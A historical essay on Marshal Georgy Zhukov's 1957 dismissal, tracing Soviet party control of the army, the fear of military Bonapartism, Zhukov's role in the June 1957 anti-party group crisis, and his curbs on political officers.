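# The removal of Marshal Zhukov in 1957 and the party's fear of a military Bonaparte

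## The Soviet army, the party and the word "Bonapartism"

Georgy Zhukov (1896–1974) was the best-known Soviet commander of the Second World War and, from February 1955, the Soviet minister of defence. On 26 October 1957 he flew home from an official visit to Yugoslavia and Albania and learned that he was no longer minister. A week later the Communist Party announced that he had also lost his seats on its two leading bodies, the Presidium and the Central Committee. Its main complaint was that he had worked to take the armed forces out of the party's control. Four months before his dismissal, he had helped Nikita Khrushchev, the party's First Secretary, survive an attempt by his colleagues to depose him. Party speakers later used an older term, Bonapartism, for Zhukov's offence.

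The CIA's *Party-Military Relations in the USSR and the Fall of Marshal Zhukov* (1959), written from outside the Soviet system and admittedly speculative in places, traces the quarrel to a peculiarity of that system. A Soviet general commanded his troops, but the party kept its own people inside his command, and they answered to their own superiors.

### The bodies that ruled

The Soviet Union had a government with ministries, but the Communist Party told the government what to do. Formally, authority in the party rose from the membership. A congress of delegates elected the Central Committee, which elected the Presidium, called the Politburo before 1952 and again after 1966. The International Comparative Political Parties Project (ICPP) counted between 125 and 175 full members of the Central Committee in this period, and nearly as many candidate members, who had no vote. Most were regional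 party secretaries and ministers, with a few marshals among them. In his report to the congress of October 1952, *On Changes in the Rules of the Communist Party*, Khrushchev (1953) proposed that congresses meet at least every four years and that the Central Committee hold a plenum, or full meeting, at least every six months. The Presidium would direct the Central Committee's work between plenums.

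In practice the Presidium, which had eleven full members in early 1957, settled policy, and the Central Committee ratified it. The CIA's *Recent Developments in Political Status of Soviet Armed Forces*, a study of September 1955, treated the Presidium as the final policy-making body and stressed that Zhukov, though already defence minister, was not a member. The Secretariat, headed by Khrushchev, handled day-to-day business. Its full-time staff worked in sections called "departments of the Central Committee", although the Central Committee did not run them.

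The party's formal rules still constrained the Presidium somewhat. Under the rules that Khrushchev put to the congress, only a congress or a plenum could expel someone from the Central Committee, and a plenum needed a two-thirds majority to do it. The Presidium could have a minister dismissed quickly, but to strip him of his party rank it had to summon the Central Committee and win the vote. When the Presidium split, as it did in June 1957, only the plenum had a recognised right to overrule the majority.

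### Who controlled a regiment

A colonel commanding a regiment in the mid-1950s received his orders from the minister of defence through the military district (or, for troops abroad, the group of forces), the army and the division. Any army has such a chain, but the party had added others alongside it.

The colonel's deputy for political affairs, the *zampolit* or political officer, wore the same uniform and ranked below him. He organised political instruction, looked after morale and discipline, and reported on how reliable the men and their officers were. He answered both to the colonel and to the political officer at the next level up, who had appointed him. The CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) describes the higher levels as political departments at army headquarters, political directorates in the military districts and fleets, and the Main Political Directorate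 in Moscow. That study covers a later army, but it broadly agrees with the 1959 account. The political officer's view of his commander also counted when the commander came up for promotion. The CIA's analysts in 1959 thought that the political officer's double loyalty often led him to interfere, above all in training, where political lectures and military exercises competed for the same hours.

The regiment also had a party organisation, made up of all the party members serving in it, almost certainly including the colonel. In October 1952 Marshal Aleksandr Vasilevsky, then minister of war, said that 86.4 per cent of officers belonged to the party or to its youth league, the Komsomol. At a party meeting the colonel sat among his own captains and sergeants, in principle as their equal. The party rules of 1952 gave each member the right to criticise any party worker at such a meeting. Members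 already had the right to report failings to higher party bodies, as far up as the Central Committee, and the new rules made this a duty. Khrushchev told the congress that the party could not have one discipline for leaders and another for the rank and file, and he threatened punishment for any superior who obstructed a complaint.

The party organisation in the army was weaker than its civilian counterpart. In a factory, party members checked whether the management was carrying out its instructions, but in a regiment they had no right to check whether a commander was carrying out his orders. They elected their own secretary, though the political officer nominated the candidate. But the CIA's analysts noted that neither the party rules nor the army's 1951 service regulations exempted a commander's performance of his duties from criticism. Nobody could debate a commander's order, but anybody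 could debate his conduct, and no document clearly separated the two.

Finally, the security service had its own officers in the regiment. In 1946 the government moved military counter-intelligence from the armed forces ministry to the Ministry of State Security, a forerunner of the KGB (founded in 1954), formalising what had been the practice for some time. These officers recruited informers among the troops, many of them under cover, and reported through a chain that bypassed the army. The CIA's *Politics and the Soviet Army*, written in March 1954, described every such informer as a potential enemy of any group of officers that tried to follow its own line. A military plot needs several commanders who trust one another and whose troops will move when told, but each commander would have had to assume that his deputy, his party secretary and an unknown number of his staff were reporting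 to somebody else.

*Political controls in the Red Army* (1966), a paper from the American research institute RAND, described a system of overlapping and rival authorities that kept officers unsure of their standing. Much of the Western literature on these controls relied on émigrés and defectors, who had reason to dwell on surveillance. The structure of the system is not in doubt, but it is much harder to say how heavily it affected an officer in a quiet garrison.

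### A directorate with two masters

The political officers' chain of command led up to the head of the Main Political Directorate, who had two superiors. In Zhukov's time this was Colonel General Aleksei Zheltov. The directorate was part of the Ministry of Defence, so Zheltov was nominally subordinate to the minister. It also worked "with the rights of" a Central Committee department, in the official Soviet phrase, and in that capacity he reported to the Secretariat and the Presidium. The minister could issue directives on political training, but Zheltov could take any objections directly to the party leaders, and in the last resort he answered only to them.

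Attaching political officers to both the army and the party made sense. Commanders could have shut them out of the life of the unit if they had stood outside the military structure. If they had belonged only to the army, the party would have learned about it only what the minister chose to pass on. The arrangement let the leadership explain its policies to the troops and gave it a second source of news about them. It also gave the Directorate two superiors and left unclear which of them prevailed when they disagreed.

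For most of Soviet history, nobody had to settle whether the defence minister or the party ran the army's political directorate. Leon Trotsky, Kliment Voroshilov and Nikolai Bulganin all ran the armed forces while holding seats in the party's ruling body, but they had come to the army as party politicians. Zhukov, a full member of the Presidium from June 1957, was the first career soldier with the standing to insist on an answer. The CIA's 1959 study attributed his downfall chiefly to his apparent belief that a directorate housed in his ministry was his to run.

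### One-man command and the Military Councils

Under the Soviet doctrine of one-man command (*yedinonachaliye*), a unit's commander alone gives its orders. This replaced an arrangement from the civil war, when the Bolsheviks took officers of the old tsarist army into the Red Army and set a political commissar beside each commander to countersign his orders. The CIA's 1954 estimate was that about 48,000 of these officers were taken in between June 1918 and August 1920. As communists rose through the ranks to become commanders, the second signature seemed less necessary. The party made one-man command the norm in 1925, and from 1928 commanders who were party members also took responsibility for political training.

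Stalin brought the commissars back in 1937, while he was purging the officer corps. He abolished them in 1940, after heavy losses in the war against Finland, restored them in July 1941 as the front collapsed under the German invasion, and abolished them again in October 1942. From then on the political officer was the commander's deputy and had no veto. Political officers still interfered so much that the authorities issued a directive in 1951 confining them to political work.

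Under one-man command, a commander answered for everything in his unit, including its political education. This could mean that he controlled the political officer's work, or only that he took the blame when it was poor, while the political officer and the party members remained free to point out his failings. The party praised one-man command in its documents for decades without specifying which it meant, and Zhukov chose the reading that favoured commanders.

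Above the corps, the principle gave way, at least in form, to committees. Each military district, fleet, group of forces and army had a Military Council. As the CIA described it in 1980, the council consisted of the commander, who presided, his first deputy, his chief of staff, the head of the political directorate and the region's civilian party secretary. The commander signed the council's orders, but a member who disagreed could appeal to the next level up. The civilian secretary learned about manoeuvres and construction in his territory and gave Moscow another channel of reports. Khrushchev knew the institution well, having spent much of the war as the political member of such councils at the front.

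The party also drew generals into its committees. In 1954 nine of eleven district commanders whose territories held party elections gained seats on the bureau, or inner leadership, of their republic's party. A defector whom the CIA quoted in 1955 said the purpose was to bind officers more closely to party discipline by giving them a share in party work. This is one man's opinion, though it fits the pattern. A seat on a bureau gave a general status but also made him answerable to another group of colleagues.

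### From Napoleon to Tukhachevsky

The fear behind these arrangements came from French history. On 9 November 1799, the 18th of Brumaire in the revolutionary calendar, General Napoleon Bonaparte overthrew the Directory, the five-man executive that governed the French Republic. The coup was largely the idea of politicians, chiefly Emmanuel Sieyès, who wanted a new constitution and needed a popular soldier to force it through. They expected to stay in control, but within weeks Bonaparte was First Consul, and in 1804 he made himself emperor. Later revolutionaries concluded that a revolution might be overthrown by its own most successful general, and that civilians who call on a general to settle their quarrels may be unable to remove him from politics afterwards.

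Karl Marx used the idea differently, to describe a kind of state and the social conditions that produced it. In December 1851 Napoleon's nephew, Louis-Napoleon, the elected president of France, dissolved the National Assembly by force. A year later he too became emperor. In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Marx attributed the success of a man he considered a mediocrity to a deadlock between classes. The propertied classes feared the workers and had lost faith in their own parliament, so they gave up political power to keep their property. The peasants, scattered over millions of smallholdings and unable to organise, voted for a famous name. The executive, with its army and vast bureaucracy, seemed to rise above all the classes. This explanation did not depend on the ruler being a great soldier, which Louis-Napoleon was not.

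Lenin kept to this meaning in the summer of 1917, when he wrote that Alexander Kerensky's provisional government was taking its first steps into Bonapartism, manoeuvring between hostile classes and relying on the military. Weeks later General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards Petrograd, giving Russians a more straightforward example of Bonapartism. Once the Bolsheviks held power, the simpler meaning prevailed, and a Bonaparte was a popular general who would use the army to take the revolution for himself.

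Trotsky was the obvious candidate for a Soviet Bonaparte. He had built the Red Army and led it through the civil war, and only Lenin was better known. As Lenin lay ill in 1923, Trotsky's rivals in the leadership, Stalin among them, let the comparison damage him. It became more damaging that winter when Vladimir Antonov-Ovseenko, who ran the army's political administration and was responsible for keeping the army loyal to the leadership, took Trotsky's side in the party debate. The leadership replaced him in January 1924, and a year later Trotsky gave up the war commissariat. The CIA's 1954 study observed that Trotsky had made little use of that office in the struggle, had fought with speeches and pamphlets, and had not tried to rally the army for a coup. In exile, he called Stalin's regime Bonapartist in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937). He used the word in a sense close to Marx's, for a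 personal dictatorship that rested on police and officers and stood above a divided society.

The suspicion became deadly in the case of Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who had been compared to Napoleon since the 1920s. He was a former tsarist lieutenant who had commanded the Soviet offensive against Poland at twenty-seven and later became a leading theorist of mechanised war. In 1930 the political police extracted statements from two arrested officers that he was thinking of a military dictatorship, but Stalin looked into the matter and cleared him. In May 1937 the police arrested Tukhachevsky and forced him to confess. On 11 June a secret military court condemned him and seven other senior commanders to death for spying and plotting to seize power. In 1954 CIA analysts thought it might never be known whether anyone had seriously planned a coup. The Soviet Supreme Court quashed the verdict in January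 1957, nine months before Zhukov's dismissal, and historians who have since worked on the files have generally found no plot.

The purge that followed removed three of the army's five marshals, all eleven deputy commissars of war and, by the CIA's count, 75 of the 80 members of the Supreme Military Council. In the same study, the CIA relied on Japanese and former Soviet informants to estimate that the army lost about half its officer corps. Archival research has since greatly reduced that estimate, but not the figures for the most senior ranks. The officers did not unite to resist. According to the study, the arrests opened the way to rapid promotion for some younger officers.

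The fear of a Bonaparte was out of proportion to Russian experience. A 1954 analysis went back as far as the sixteenth century and found that the army tended to break up or remain inactive in a political crisis. The Decembrist officers failed in 1825, and so did the sailors who rebelled at Kronstadt in 1921. The exception was the eighteenth century, when the Guards regiments influenced the choice of four monarchs after Peter the Great. They did not need the whole army for this, because they were a small force stationed in the capital, close to the throne. A man could be accused of Bonapartism without having plotted anything. Trotsky had not attempted a plot, and Tukhachevsky's existed only in confessions, but both men had a reputation of their own and a following among soldiers.

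### Zhukov before 1953

Zhukov was born to poor peasants and apprenticed to a furrier. He served in the tsar's cavalry, joined the Red Army in the civil war and entered the party in 1919. In August 1939 he routed a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border. In the war with Germany he directed the defence of Moscow, became deputy supreme commander under Stalin in August 1942, helped to plan the counter-offensive at Stalingrad, and led the army group that took Berlin. He accepted the German surrender, and in June 1945 he reviewed the victory parade on Red Square on a white horse. General Dwight Eisenhower, his American counterpart in occupied Germany, saw him with Stalin in Moscow that August and judged him a great favourite of Stalin's.

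Within a year Zhukov had fallen from favour. Stalin recalled him from Germany in the spring of 1946, gave him command of the ground forces and removed him in June. An order in Stalin's name accused him of lacking modesty and of claiming credit for other people's victories. The case rested partly on a statement that the security police had obtained from Aleksandr Novikov, the imprisoned air force commander. Zhukov went to command a minor military district in Odessa, and in 1948 moved to the Urals, even further from Moscow. He also lost his place on the Central Committee. Otago Daily Times' *Red Army Command* (1946), a short report from that July, repeated a rumour that he had brought a circle of favourite staff officers home from Germany and that they had formed "a solid pro-Zhukov military junto within the Kremlin". No evidence has emerged to support this.

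In 1954, CIA analysts thought Zhukov's popularity was the basic cause of this exile and his friendliness with Western commanders possibly another. They also had a report of a clash with Stalin's son Vasily, an air force general. Stalin did not arrest Zhukov or exclude him permanently. The congress of October 1952, which also adopted the new party rules, elected him a candidate member of the Central Committee. He held the Urals command until February 1953, a few weeks before Stalin died, although American analysts believed he had been back in Moscow since 1950 or 1951. He had already argued, after the Finnish war of 1939–40, that the army should keep political officers' powers within strict limits.

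## How Khrushchev came to depend on Zhukov, 1953 to June 1957

Stalin died on 5 March 1953 and left no agreed successor. Georgy Malenkov became premier, Lavrenty Beria took charge of the police and the security service, Vyacheslav Molotov returned to the foreign ministry, and Khrushchev ran the party Secretariat. Nikolai Bulganin became minister of defence, with Zhukov, just back from the Urals, as a first deputy. The new rulers called this collective leadership, but it lasted only until the others agreed that they feared Beria most.

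### The arrest of Beria

Beria's ministry guarded the Kremlin, supplied the leaders' bodyguards and ran the informers inside the army. Anyone who wanted to arrest him needed armed men from outside the ministry, and only the army had them. By his own account, Khrushchev first won over Malenkov, until then Beria's closest ally, and then the other members of the Presidium one at a time. Historians generally accept that Khrushchev was the chief organiser, although nearly all the testimony comes from the men who overthrew Beria.

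The participants' memoirs agree on the outline of Beria's arrest but differ over who led it. Khrushchev and Bulganin turned to Colonel General Kirill Moskalenko, who commanded Moscow's air defences, and Moskalenko picked a handful of officers he trusted. Zhukov joined them only on the day of the arrest, 26 June 1953. Officers normally gave up their weapons at the Kremlin gates, so Bulganin brought the group in by official car with pistols hidden. They waited in a room next to the Presidium meeting and went in early in the afternoon, at a signal from Malenkov. Khrushchev remembered Zhukov ordering Beria to put his hands up, while Zhukov remembered seizing and searching him. Moskalenko wrote that his own men held the guns and that Zhukov had come unarmed.

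Getting Beria out was harder because the Kremlin guard still answered to his ministry, so the officers held him until nightfall. Moskalenko recalled sending for about thirty officers from his headquarters, who drove into the Kremlin and took over the guard posts inside. They then moved Beria to a military guardhouse, and later to a bunker at the headquarters of the Moscow Military District. Meanwhile, units of the Kantemirov tank division and the Taman motor rifle division, both stationed near the capital, had moved into the city to deter the ministry's troops. By most accounts, the tanks stayed outside the Kremlin and a few dozen officers carried out the operation inside. In December a secret court under Marshal Ivan Konev sentenced Beria to death, and one of the arresting officers shot him.

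Zhukov had neither planned the arrest nor chosen the men, but he had lent his name to it. In July a plenum promoted him to full membership of the Central Committee. Abramova's *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR* (2013) describes the officers as carrying out the party leaders' will, and notes that the politicians took the credit. Khrushchev's son recalled that the arrest was his father's favourite story. Abramova also sees it as a precedent. The army was the only body with enough force and public standing to stand up to the police, and after 1953 the leaders began to regard it as the main support of their power.

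### Minister and candidate member

With Beria gone, Khrushchev and Malenkov were the main rivals. In *Khrushchev and the "Anti-Party Group"* (1962), the CIA analyst Avis Bohlen describes how Malenkov staked his premiership on producing more consumer goods, while Khrushchev built a following in the party apparatus and promoted a scheme to plough virgin land in the east. The two programmes competed for the same investment. In February 1955 Khrushchev forced Malenkov out of the premiership on the charge of neglecting heavy industry, probably with the support of Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, two of Stalin's oldest associates. Bulganin became premier and Zhukov succeeded him as minister of defence.

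In February 1956, the Twentieth Party Congress made Zhukov a candidate member of the Presidium, which meant he could speak at its meetings but not vote. At the same congress, Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a closed session. Malenkov, Molotov, Kaganovich and Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state, had argued against the speech. Zhukov later said he could not remember one Presidium meeting without a row between Khrushchev and either Kaganovich or Molotov.

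Zhukov was, if anything, more insistent than Khrushchev on confronting Stalin's record. He headed a commission on the rehabilitation of former prisoners of war, and he drafted a speech for a plenum planned for June 1956 that criticised "certain comrades" for wanting to leave that record alone. The plenum never met. Abramova suggests that the draft may have made the older leaders wary. They had signed death warrants in the 1930s, many of them for officers.

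Khrushchev's position weakened that autumn, after unrest in Poland and an uprising in Hungary that the Soviet army put down. Bohlen records rumours in November and December that he was about to lose his post. He recovered, and in February 1957 pushed through a plan to abolish most of the industrial ministries in Moscow and hand their work to regional councils. This broke up the organisations that gave several of his colleagues their influence. In May he promised, without the Presidium's agreement, that the country would soon overtake the United States in meat and milk per head. He also let his rivals see that he might use their part in Stalin's executions against them. Shortly before the June crisis, the Presidium voted to rehabilitate Marshal Tukhachevsky and other executed commanders. By his own later account, Khrushchev asked Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich whether they were sincere now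 or had been sincere when they approved the executions.

### Four days in the Presidium

By June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium were ready to remove Khrushchev: Malenkov, Molotov, Kaganovich, Bulganin, Voroshilov and two economic administrators, Mikhail Pervukhin and Maksim Saburov. Khrushchev could count on Anastas Mikoyan, Mikhail Suslov and Aleksei Kirichenko. The opposition chose to act on Tuesday 18 June, when Suslov was on holiday and Kirichenko was in Ukraine. Saburov was leaving for Warsaw, but Khrushchev's opponents would still outnumber him and Mikoyan six to two.

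The plotters also had to consider who would back them with force, and the army was the only candidate. The interior minister was Khrushchev's appointee, and they distrusted Ivan Serov, the head of the KGB, so much that they meant to dismiss him next. They had been courting Zhukov for some time, telling him he deserved full membership of the Presidium, and he had not turned them away. He visited Molotov, Malenkov and Voroshilov, and agreed that Serov should go. Saburov later quoted him as promising to flatten the security headquarters. When this came out, Khrushchev said that Zhukov had been sounding out the opposition on his behalf. This may be true, but by then Khrushchev had good reason to say it. The plotters had their doubts as well, and put off asking Zhukov directly until the day they acted.

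Brown (2025), in *‘She Saved Him’*, reconstructs that day from the unedited record of the plenum that followed. The plotters settled their plan in the morning, then pressed Khrushchev over lunch to call a Presidium meeting, ostensibly about speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. Around three o'clock, as the leaders gathered to receive Hungarian journalists, Mikoyan whispered to Ekaterina Furtseva that the anniversary was a cover for something. Furtseva was head of the Moscow city party, a secretary of the Central Committee and a candidate member of the Presidium. Leonid Brezhnev, another Central Committee secretary, asked her what they should do. In his first account, she said they must get Zhukov.

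Zhukov was some 65 kilometres away on exercises. Brezhnev told the plenum that Bulganin had let Zhukov go there so that he would miss the meeting. According to the transcript, both sides then sent for him: Malenkov and Shepilov (a protégé of Khrushchev's who had changed sides) on one, and Brezhnev, by arrangement with Furtseva, on the other. Zhukov drove in at 120 kilometres an hour and arrived late. Brezhnev met him outside the room and asked whose side he was on. In a passage that the transcript's editors later deleted, Brezhnev added that the decision would depend on the answer.

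Inside, the majority had already voted to put Bulganin in the chair and to discuss Khrushchev's conduct. Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich attacked his policies and manner and called for him to go. Zhukov took Khrushchev's side. With Mikoyan, Furtseva and Brezhnev, he demanded that the absent members return and that the question go to a plenum of the Central Committee. The demand was in line with party rules. It also made practical sense, since by Bohlen's estimate about a third of those who attended the plenum owed their careers to Khrushchev. After a long argument, Zhukov announced that he and his allies would walk out and take no part in the decision. Bulganin then adjourned until the next day. Khrushchev's son, however, says the meeting adjourned because the leaders had a reception to attend that evening and Furtseva said she had an appointment at six.

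Because of the delay, the plotters lost the advantage of surprise. On 19 June, as the absent members were returning, Zhukov presented papers from the archives of the Central Committee and of the Military Collegium, the court that had condemned Stalin's victims. The papers linked Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich to the killings. According to Abramova's reading of the record, Zhukov was also the first to call the opposition an "anti-party group", the name still used for it.

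Even so, he did not win the argument. Two more days of meetings ended in deadlock, with the candidate members and the secretaries offsetting the majority of full members. The opposition then proposed to abolish the post of First Secretary. Zhukov was willing to consider this, provided that Khrushchev became "secretary for general questions" instead. The offer was odd coming from someone who was helping to rescue Khrushchev, and party leaders remembered it in October.

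Meanwhile Khrushchev's supporters were calling Central Committee members to Moscow from the provinces and from embassies abroad. Many came by air. Abramova, who worked from the party archives, writes that both the Ministry of Defence and the KGB supplied aircraft; in 1962 Bohlen could report only a rumour that Zhukov had supplied planes. On Friday 21 June a delegation of about twenty, speaking for 56 members, went to the Presidium, led by Nikolai Ignatov, a regional party chief, and Marshal Konev, Zhukov's first deputy. By the time a few Presidium members came out to meet them, 86 had gathered in a nearby hall. The opposition had to agree to a plenum.

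### Zhukov before the plenum

The plenum opened on 22 June and lasted eight days. Suslov reported first. Zhukov spoke second and read out figures and documents, among them a count of 38,679 people whose death sentences Stalin, Molotov and Kaganovich had approved between February 1937 and November 1938. After that, Khrushchev's accusers had to answer for their own conduct. Zhukov at first said that the party should deal with them internally, but when they would not repent he called for criminal penalties. Konev, claiming to speak for the army's commanders, demanded that Khrushchev's opponents be removed from the Central Committee.

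Zhukov went further than was comfortable for his own side when he said that other former members of Stalin's Politburo were also guilty, though they had earned forgiveness by honest work and frank admissions. He did not name them, but his listeners knew whom he meant. He said he had never sent anyone to be shot and invited the plenum to check. Khrushchev could not say the same. He admitted that he had believed what he was told about Iona Yakir, one of the condemned generals, and had voted to brand him a traitor.

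By the fourth day the delegates were openly mocking the ringleaders. The *Transcript of CPSU CC Plenum, Evening* (1957) records laughter as Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, proposed sending them to paint landscapes, like Churchill. On 29 June the plenum expelled Malenkov, Molotov, Kaganovich and Shepilov from the Presidium and the Central Committee, with only Molotov abstaining. Saburov lost his Presidium seat, and Pervukhin dropped to candidate member. Bulganin and Voroshilov recanted and kept their places, which helped hide from the public that a majority of the Presidium had turned against Khrushchev.

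### "Only on my order"

The best-known words of the crisis were spoken on 21 June, when the delegation appeared. Several members of the opposition panicked, and somebody cried out that tanks might surround them next. Witnesses disagreed about whether it was Saburov or Voroshilov, who denied it. Khrushchev told the plenum that he had calmed them by pointing out that these were members of the Central Committee, not tanks. He said that Zhukov, as defence minister, had protested against the slander, because tanks could move only on Zhukov's order.

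No minutes exist for the Presidium's four days, so nobody can check the exact wording, but the evidence for the remark is otherwise good. Khrushchev repeated it more than once within days, to an audience that included Zhukov and most of those who had been at the Presidium meeting, and at that point he meant it as praise. Abramova found it in the uncorrected shorthand record and showed that the editors had cut it from the printed version. Many years later, Mikoyan gave a different account, in which Molotov walked past Zhukov in the Kremlin and asked whether he had ordered up the tanks as well, and Zhukov replied that they would move only on his order.

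In both versions Zhukov is answering an accusation by saying that he had given no order, so no tanks were coming. By October Mikoyan was quoting the same words as a claim to power, and complaining that the tanks would apparently move on the minister's order but not on the Central Committee's. The words can be read either way, and they were alarming because they described the chain of command accurately.

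Zhukov is also supposed to have threatened to appeal to the army and the people over the Presidium's head. Writers often run this second remark together with the first, but the evidence for it is much weaker. At the June plenum he claimed only to have said that he and his allies would leave, go to the Central Committee and "tell the people", and an editor added the part about the people to the transcript afterwards. In July, at party meetings in Moscow and the Belorussian town of Borisov, this had become a warning that he would turn to the people and the army and that they would support him. In October he spoke of an appeal to the party organisations in the army, and his memoirs give other versions. Speakers at the October plenum established that he had said nothing of the kind in the Presidium. Abramova concludes that he had threatened to walk out, and that he enlarged the threat in later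 accounts as he came to see how important he had been.

### Who saved Khrushchev?

Several people later claimed the credit for Khrushchev's victory. Mikoyan wrote in his memoirs that he had saved Khrushchev, and made a point of calling Furtseva's part insignificant. Zhukov recalled that a demoralised Khrushchev had begged him to save the situation and promised never to forget it. Khrushchev told the Yugoslav ambassador in July that Mikoyan had been passive, and left the impression that the victory was mainly Khrushchev's own.

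Historians disagree about how much Zhukov mattered in June 1957. Abramova calls the army the decisive factor. Both sides waited for Zhukov on the first day, and his documents shifted the dispute from Khrushchev's manners to a reckoning with Stalin's terror. Siegelbaum's short essay *The Anti-Party Group* credits Zhukov's transport planes. In 1959 the CIA's analysts thought that contemporaries had "considerably exaggerated" his personal role. They were arguing, perhaps rightly, against the theory that Khrushchev had later dismissed him to forestall a coup, but they had no access to the plenum's records. As late as 1962, their colleague Bohlen repeated a report that Zhukov had appeared only towards the end of the plenum, to reaffirm his support for Khrushchev. In fact, Zhukov had spoken second on the opening day.

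Brown's case for Furtseva rests on firmer evidence. The editors of the official transcript changed Brezhnev's testimony so that her answer, "We must get Zhukov", became a decision they had reached together. By September 1957, Western reporters were already crediting her with summoning the Central Committee. She was well placed to do it, since she sat in both the Presidium and the Secretariat and ran the Moscow party. But writers disagree about whether she telephoned Zhukov, Serov or somebody else, and the claim that she held up the Presidium by speaking for up to six hours comes from later hearsay.

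The transcript is weak evidence for deciding between them, because its editors both reduced and added to Zhukov's part in it. They cut more than three dozen of his interjections but added his name to Suslov's opening report, where Suslov had left it out.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The case for Furtseva is also evidence of Zhukov's importance, since her first thought was to send for him. On 18 June he helped to win a day's delay, although the vote stood at six to two and he had no vote himself. He could not break the deadlock, which ended only when a large Central Committee delegation arrived. No troops moved, but his refusal to join the plotters left them with no means of enforcing their majority. Bohlen reports that Bulganin had posted guards around the building, but the delegation got past them. With Zhukov, the defence minister, on the other side, Bulganin could hardly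 have called for more. Khrushchev probably could not have survived if Zhukov had opposed him, but he also needed the Central Committee's support.

### The reward and the Leningrad speeches

On 29 June the plenum elected Zhukov a full member of the Presidium, along with Furtseva and Brezhnev. Khrushchev now owed Zhukov a great deal, and Zhukov did nothing to help him forget it. That debt may have contributed to Zhukov's fall four months later.

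At a meeting of the Moscow garrison's party members early in July, Zhukov still used the customary promise that the armed forces would answer the first call of "the party and the government". In the middle of the month he went to Leningrad for the navy's annual holiday, and crowds turned out to cheer him. On 15 July he told workers at the Bolshevik factory that the anti-party group had resisted the exposure of those chiefly responsible for breaking the law under Stalin, and that its members had lost the right even to call themselves communists. The plenum, however, had left them all in the party. He then assured the workers, in the name of the armed forces, that the army and navy stood ready to carry out the will of the people. Abramova thinks this assurance made the army sound like the guarantor of the political settlement because it came straight after the attack on the group.

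The newspapers printed a shortened text with abrupt jumps between topics, and the CIA's analysts inferred that Zhukov had said more than the editors published. In October he admitted that he had wanted to praise himself a little in these speeches. Diplomats and correspondents in Moscow had noticed the self-praise over the summer, and several remarked that he was behaving as though he ranked second only to Khrushchev.

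## How Zhukov reduced the powers of political officers, 1955 to 1957

Zhukov began changing political work in the army soon after he became minister in February 1955, more than two years before the Leningrad speeches. Until April 1957 he relied on his own orders, directives and speeches. In 1959 CIA analysts pieced these measures together from intelligence reports, Soviet newspapers and broadcasts. Kletskov (1962), a serving Soviet political officer, gives the party's side in *The October Plenum of the CPSU Central Committee, 1957*, a thesis written at Tartu State University. Kletskov repeats the party's verdict on Zhukov throughout, but also quotes speeches and describes incidents that show how the new rules worked in a regiment or on a ship.

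### Criticism of commanders

Before 1955 a party member could criticise almost anything his commander did, as long as he did not debate an order. Soon after taking office, Zhukov apparently issued a secret order forbidding party meetings to criticise how commanders carried out their "service duties". The CIA knew of at least two later occasions when commanders cited such an order to silence political officers. In January 1956 Zhukov announced the rule openly at a party conference of the Moscow Military District, saying that attempts to criticise commanders' performance of their service duties had been made and "deserve condemnation".

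A commander's service duties go far beyond giving orders and include training, discipline, combat readiness and the state of the barracks. If a party meeting could not discuss these, it could discuss little about him except his private conduct and his record as a party member.

At a conference in January 1957, according to Kletskov, the secretaries of the navy's party organisations pressed hard on the question of criticism. Komarov, the head of the navy's political directorate, told them that criticising officers' service activity could do no good while the party was strengthening one-man command. He suggested a way round the ban. If training was poor and an officer was to blame, members could criticise the party bureau, the small committee that ran the unit's party organisation. The officer would be in the room and would draw his own conclusions, though nobody had named him. Komarov also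 said that if a sailor described the faults of one of the ship's departments without criticising its commander's orders, the commander would surely put things right and would have no reason to take offence.

Komarov said this nine months before Zhukov fell, when he had nothing to gain by discrediting the minister, so it is good evidence that the ban was real. It also shows that a senior political officer was helping to enforce it. Most party members in the forces were officers, and Kletskov says that a party organisation might include only one or two ordinary sailors, so exempting officers left almost nobody to criticise. Kletskov adds that meetings had no right to order an officer to correct a fault.

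Kletskov also gives examples of how commanders behaved under the rule. In a regiment in the Transbaikal Military District, party members complained that the barracks had no light and that the soldiers had nothing to do in the evenings. The commander replied that this was interference in his service duties, and walked out. In the Tallinn garrison, when nobody reported to a battalion commander as he entered a Komsomol meeting, he ordered the young men to stand up and sit down repeatedly. Such stories came out after October 1957, when the party was inviting complaints about Zhukov's methods, and they cannot show how common this conduct was. The Transbaikal case does show how broadly a commander could interpret his "service duties", since a complaint about lighting questioned neither an order nor a tactical decision.

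### What soldiers studied

Military exercises and political studies had long competed for training hours, and Zhukov decided in favour of the exercises. In October 1955 *Red Star*, the army's newspaper, announced that political studies would include many more military themes and give them more time. Each platoon leader, a lieutenant in the chain of command, would now teach political studies to his own soldiers and be responsible for the results, taking over work that had been central to the political officer's job.

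During 1956 the military press promoted what it called a "unified process" of military and political education, which CIA analysts compared to the integrated training of Western armies. Instructors now taught military courtesy, discipline, patriotism and service traditions, all formerly political subjects, together with purely military ones. They spent fewer hours on Marxism-Leninism, political economy and party history. According to the CIA, Zhukov wanted duty hours for practical training and thought soldiers could learn theory in their own time.

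Zhukov nevertheless kept up political instruction. In September 1955 *Red Star* called for political information sessions at least three times a week, compulsory for enlisted men, and objected to units' using the time for military training. Two months later Radio Volga, the ministry's station for the troops in East Germany, complained that there were too few qualified lecturers and that those in charge of political lectures rarely gave any themselves. The ministry was cutting the hours for theory while demanding that political officers teach the rest of the programme better. The party restored those hours within months of Zhukov's dismissal.

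### Political officers as soldiers

Many commanders thought political officers lectured about war without knowing how to fight one. In May 1955 the navy's newspaper argued that political officers had to be expert in naval as well as political affairs, because otherwise they could not help anyone else. In March 1956 Zhukov turned this into policy by making tactical commanders personally responsible for the military training of their political officers and requiring every major headquarters to report on its progress.

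The change made political officers more useful and probably less independent. A political officer reported on his commander to the higher political department, but the commander now supervised the officer's training and reported on it. The party evidently saw no threat in the training itself, since it continued the policy after 1957.

Zhukov set out his wider plans in April 1956, at a national conference of the armed forces' political officers. He opened by attacking their headquarters, the Main Political Directorate, which had not called the leading political officers together for seven years. He told them that poor political training in some units had caused "intolerable laxities" in discipline, and demanded that they fundamentally rebuild military and political education. He wanted political officers to leave their offices and spend time with the troops instead of judging units from papers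 and reports. He called their propaganda unrealistic and remote from the units' problems. He also said that officers had to stop relying on quotations in their thinking, a habit left over from the cult of Stalin.

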